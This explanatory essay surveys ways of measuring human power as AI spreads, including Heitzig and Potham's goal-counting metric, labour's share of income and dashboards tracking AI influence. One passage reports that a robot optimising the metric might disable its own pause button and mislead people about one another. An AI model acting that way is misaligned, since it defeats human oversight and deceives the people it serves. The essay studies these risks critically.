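Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, counted goals instead of outcomes. They wanted an objective for AI systems, so that a machine would act to increase people's power without having to guess what they want. For one person the measure is:

power = log₂ (V₁^ζ + V₂^ζ + V₃^ζ + …)

Each V is the probability that the person would reach a particular goal if they had it, and the sum covers every goal they might have. The exponent ζ (zeta), which the two researchers set to 2, gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably. Someone who can choose between two certain results has log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different possible results, can reach each one with probability ½, so the sum is 4 × (½)² = 1 and the power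 is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

This is close to a numerical version of responsiveness, because V describes what would happen if the person wanted something else. It also doesn't count results that match a person's wishes by coincidence. If a town gets clean water whatever a resident does, and no other result is possible, the resident has only one goal that is certain to be met, which gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits, even if they want clean water.

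The probabilities also account for habit, error and ignorance, so the unlabelled remote control would score badly. For the same reason, adding options does not always increase a person's power. When ζ = 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β is how reliably a person picks what suits them. For a person with β = 3, that is about nineteen options. Beyond that, the extra mistakes outweigh the extra choice.

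To combine many people, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from conditions that a fair total should meet. One is that moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total. Another is that adding an all-powerful person to the population should leave it unchanged. In the simplest case these lead to:

total = −log₂ (2^(−power of person 1) + 2^(−power of person 2) + …)

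Suppose ten people can each reach eight goals with certainty, which gives each of them 3 bits of power. One of them then becomes able to reach a million goals, about 20 bits, while the other nine drop to four goals, or 2 bits. Average power rises from 3 bits to 3.8, but the formula's total falls from −0.3 to −1.2. If someone goes from two options to one, no gain by another person who already had at least two can offset the loss. The measure of long-term power also adds up later periods, giving distant ones slightly less weight.

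The 2025 version was tested on a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person's way. The robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move aside.

A country is far more complicated than that grid. Calculating the measure for one would require a model of how society works, a list of the goals people might have, and a prediction of what people would do to pursue each. The result also depends on how finely the list distinguishes between outcomes. People could score high even after losing the power to correct a machine. Heitzig and Potham report that a robot that considered itself very helpful might disable its own pause button, because people could reach more goals while it kept running. It might also mislead people about one another if that helped them to cooperate. The researchers ask independent critics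 to try to break the approach before anyone relies on it.

### A score from zero to one

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki use a simpler shorthand. They write human agency at time t as H(t), a number from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). They say this is "not a calibrated scale". Higher values mean more influence, but the scale offers no way to decide whether a country today is at 0.4 or 0.7.

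Measuring human influence with a single number requires deciding how to combine influence over different things, how to score a society where a few people have great influence and most have little, and which decisions people must be able to challenge. These choices are partly moral, so two careful observers could agree on every fact about Qatar and Norway and still disagree about their scores.

The shorthand separates current influence, H, from the chance of keeping or regaining it, which the Sienickis call Q. Q is the probability that people avoid a permanent loss of influence, given some hazardous process. A country under a temporary emergency government may have a low H but a high Q. The reverse may be true of a country that holds lively elections but could no longer run its ministries without a single AI supplier.

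### Consumer spending and labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues use two statistics as rough signs of human influence. Governments already collect both, and a lasting fall in either would suggest that this influence is shrinking.

Household spending made up about 68 per cent of American output in 2025, which gives no sign that companies have stopped needing customers. But spending would look the same whether people earned the money or received it from the state. Its share of output can also fall when companies build data centres, even if households buy as much as before. The figure also doesn't show who does the spending. Moody's Analytics estimated in 2025 that the top tenth of American earners accounted for nearly half of household spending, though other economists' estimates were lower.

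Labour's share is the better warning sign, because most people's bargaining power comes from work. It is the pay of a sector's workers divided by the value of what the sector produces (FRED, *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector*). For American businesses outside farming, it fell from 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). In the second quarter it fell to 52.8 per cent, the lowest since the official series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

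Another American figure is lower still, with employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 may be the only year since 1929 with a figure below half. This measure covers the whole economy, including government and farms, but counts only employees, while the business series includes an estimate of what the self-employed earn by their labour. Putting both on one chart would wrongly show workers losing 3.2 points of income in three months.

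Journalists and officials often confuse labor's share of business-sector output with its share of gross domestic product or national income. Nordqvist (2026), in *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, correctly describes the business series as a share of that sector's output. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, calls the same number a share of gross domestic product, and EconoTimes (2026), in *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, calls it a share of national income. A baseline has to come from one series that keeps the same definition from start to end.

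Even in a consistent series, inflation can lower labour's share in a year when employers need as many people as before. The share equals the labour cost of a unit of output divided by the unit's price, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than unit labour costs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reports that unit labour costs rose by 1.4 per cent over the year to the second quarter. The share still fell to a record low, so prices must have risen by more.

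The longer decline also began too early for AI to be the main cause. In a speech reported by EconoTimes, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said that the labour share stayed between 60 and 65 per cent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. Economists disagree about how much of the decline to attribute to foreign competition, weaker unions, more powerful companies and earlier kinds of automation. The decline somewhat supports the suspicion in *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* that people were losing influence before AI arrived, at least the influence they have through wages.

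*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) proposes a ratio that would isolate the effect of AI:

human economic power = human wages ÷ (human wages + income from AI labour)

If people earn 60 and AI labour brings in 20, people's share of the total is 75 per cent. If people later earn 80 and AI labour brings in 240, their share is 25 per cent, although they are paid more. This fall in share is the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The share is hard to measure in practice because AI systems earn no wages. The income they generate appears in company accounts as profit, together with the returns on buildings, brands and patents, and statisticians have no agreed way to separate it from these returns.

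### Proposals for tracking disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues recommend measures for the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they suggest recording AI's share of output separately from the shares of labour and capital, along with how much AI systems spend without supervision and how many major corporate decisions they shape. For culture, they suggest tracking how much widely consumed material AI produces and how common close relationships between people and AI systems become. For the state, they suggest tracking the role of AI in courts and policymaking, and the complexity of laws, since people cannot easily contest a law they cannot understand. They also want researchers to study how influence in one system turns into influence in another, as when wealth buys legislation.

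A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, has begun to collect indicators of AI's influence on the economy, culture and society. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a composite score for how power is shifting among the groups that build, use or are affected by AI. The score would show whether a few companies are gaining influence over AI's development relative to everyone else, but not whether voters are losing influence over taxes or schools.

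*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that most of the proposed figures measure how much people use AI, which can increase a person's power as well as reduce it. Programmers who let AI write all their code may be losing control of their work, or they may be building things they could never have built alone. The post suggests interviewing them about whether they can predict what their systems will do. An artist who can use a tool to make the picture they have in mind has more power than one who picks the best of fifty pictures a machine offers.

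Boudreaux suggests looking at how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. But a falling override rate could mean that the recommendations have improved or that people have stopped checking them. The online post suggests slipping in cases that a reviewer should reject and counting how many get through, which could distinguish these explanations. One reader replied that this would miss institutional failures, such as hospital staff noticing an error but not acting on it for fear of liability. RAND is also developing "agency audits", which would assess how each new model affects human decision-making.

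*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases in which the AI might lead people to false beliefs, to judgments that were not really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand and were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. With hundreds of millions of users, even that rate would affect many people. The study distinguishes these cases from gradual disempowerment, which is more lasting and structural, but describes a link between them. If teams of people and AI produce work that departs from human values and still outcompete people working alone, more and more of the economy's output will depart from those values too.

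### Wants, inequality and the way back

In the same study, people tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. Surveys of whether people feel in control could therefore show improvement while their actual control declines. Any measure that compares outcomes with what people want has the same weakness. Heitzig and Potham partly avoid it by counting goals that people might have, so no one can raise the score by persuading people to want what they already get. But someone still has to list the possible goals, and the list may omit goals that a society has lost and can no longer imagine.

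A single figure can also hide unequal influence. Labour's share counts both a chief executive's salary and a cleaner's wage, so it would not fall if all the gains went to the executive. The Banzhaf example treats workers as one bloc, which hides the weak position of groups such as coffee growers and Qatar's migrant workers. A measure that combines people's influence needs either an explicit rule for inequality, such as the one in Heitzig and Potham's total, or a separate figure for each group.

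Whether people could reverse a loss is the hardest thing to measure, because it concerns events that have not happened. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says a loss might last because AI systems that held the power would have to agree to return it, people might have lost the skills to take over, and removing AI from thousands of organizations would cost a great deal. A falling labour share does not measure any of these obstacles. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organizations test directly whether they could restore human decision-making, and that they keep enough expertise to do so. For example, a tax office could handle a sample of cases without AI every year and record how long its staff took and how many mistakes they made. If the work took twice as long each time, the office would know it was losing the ability to go back, even if all its officials kept their jobs and could still vote.
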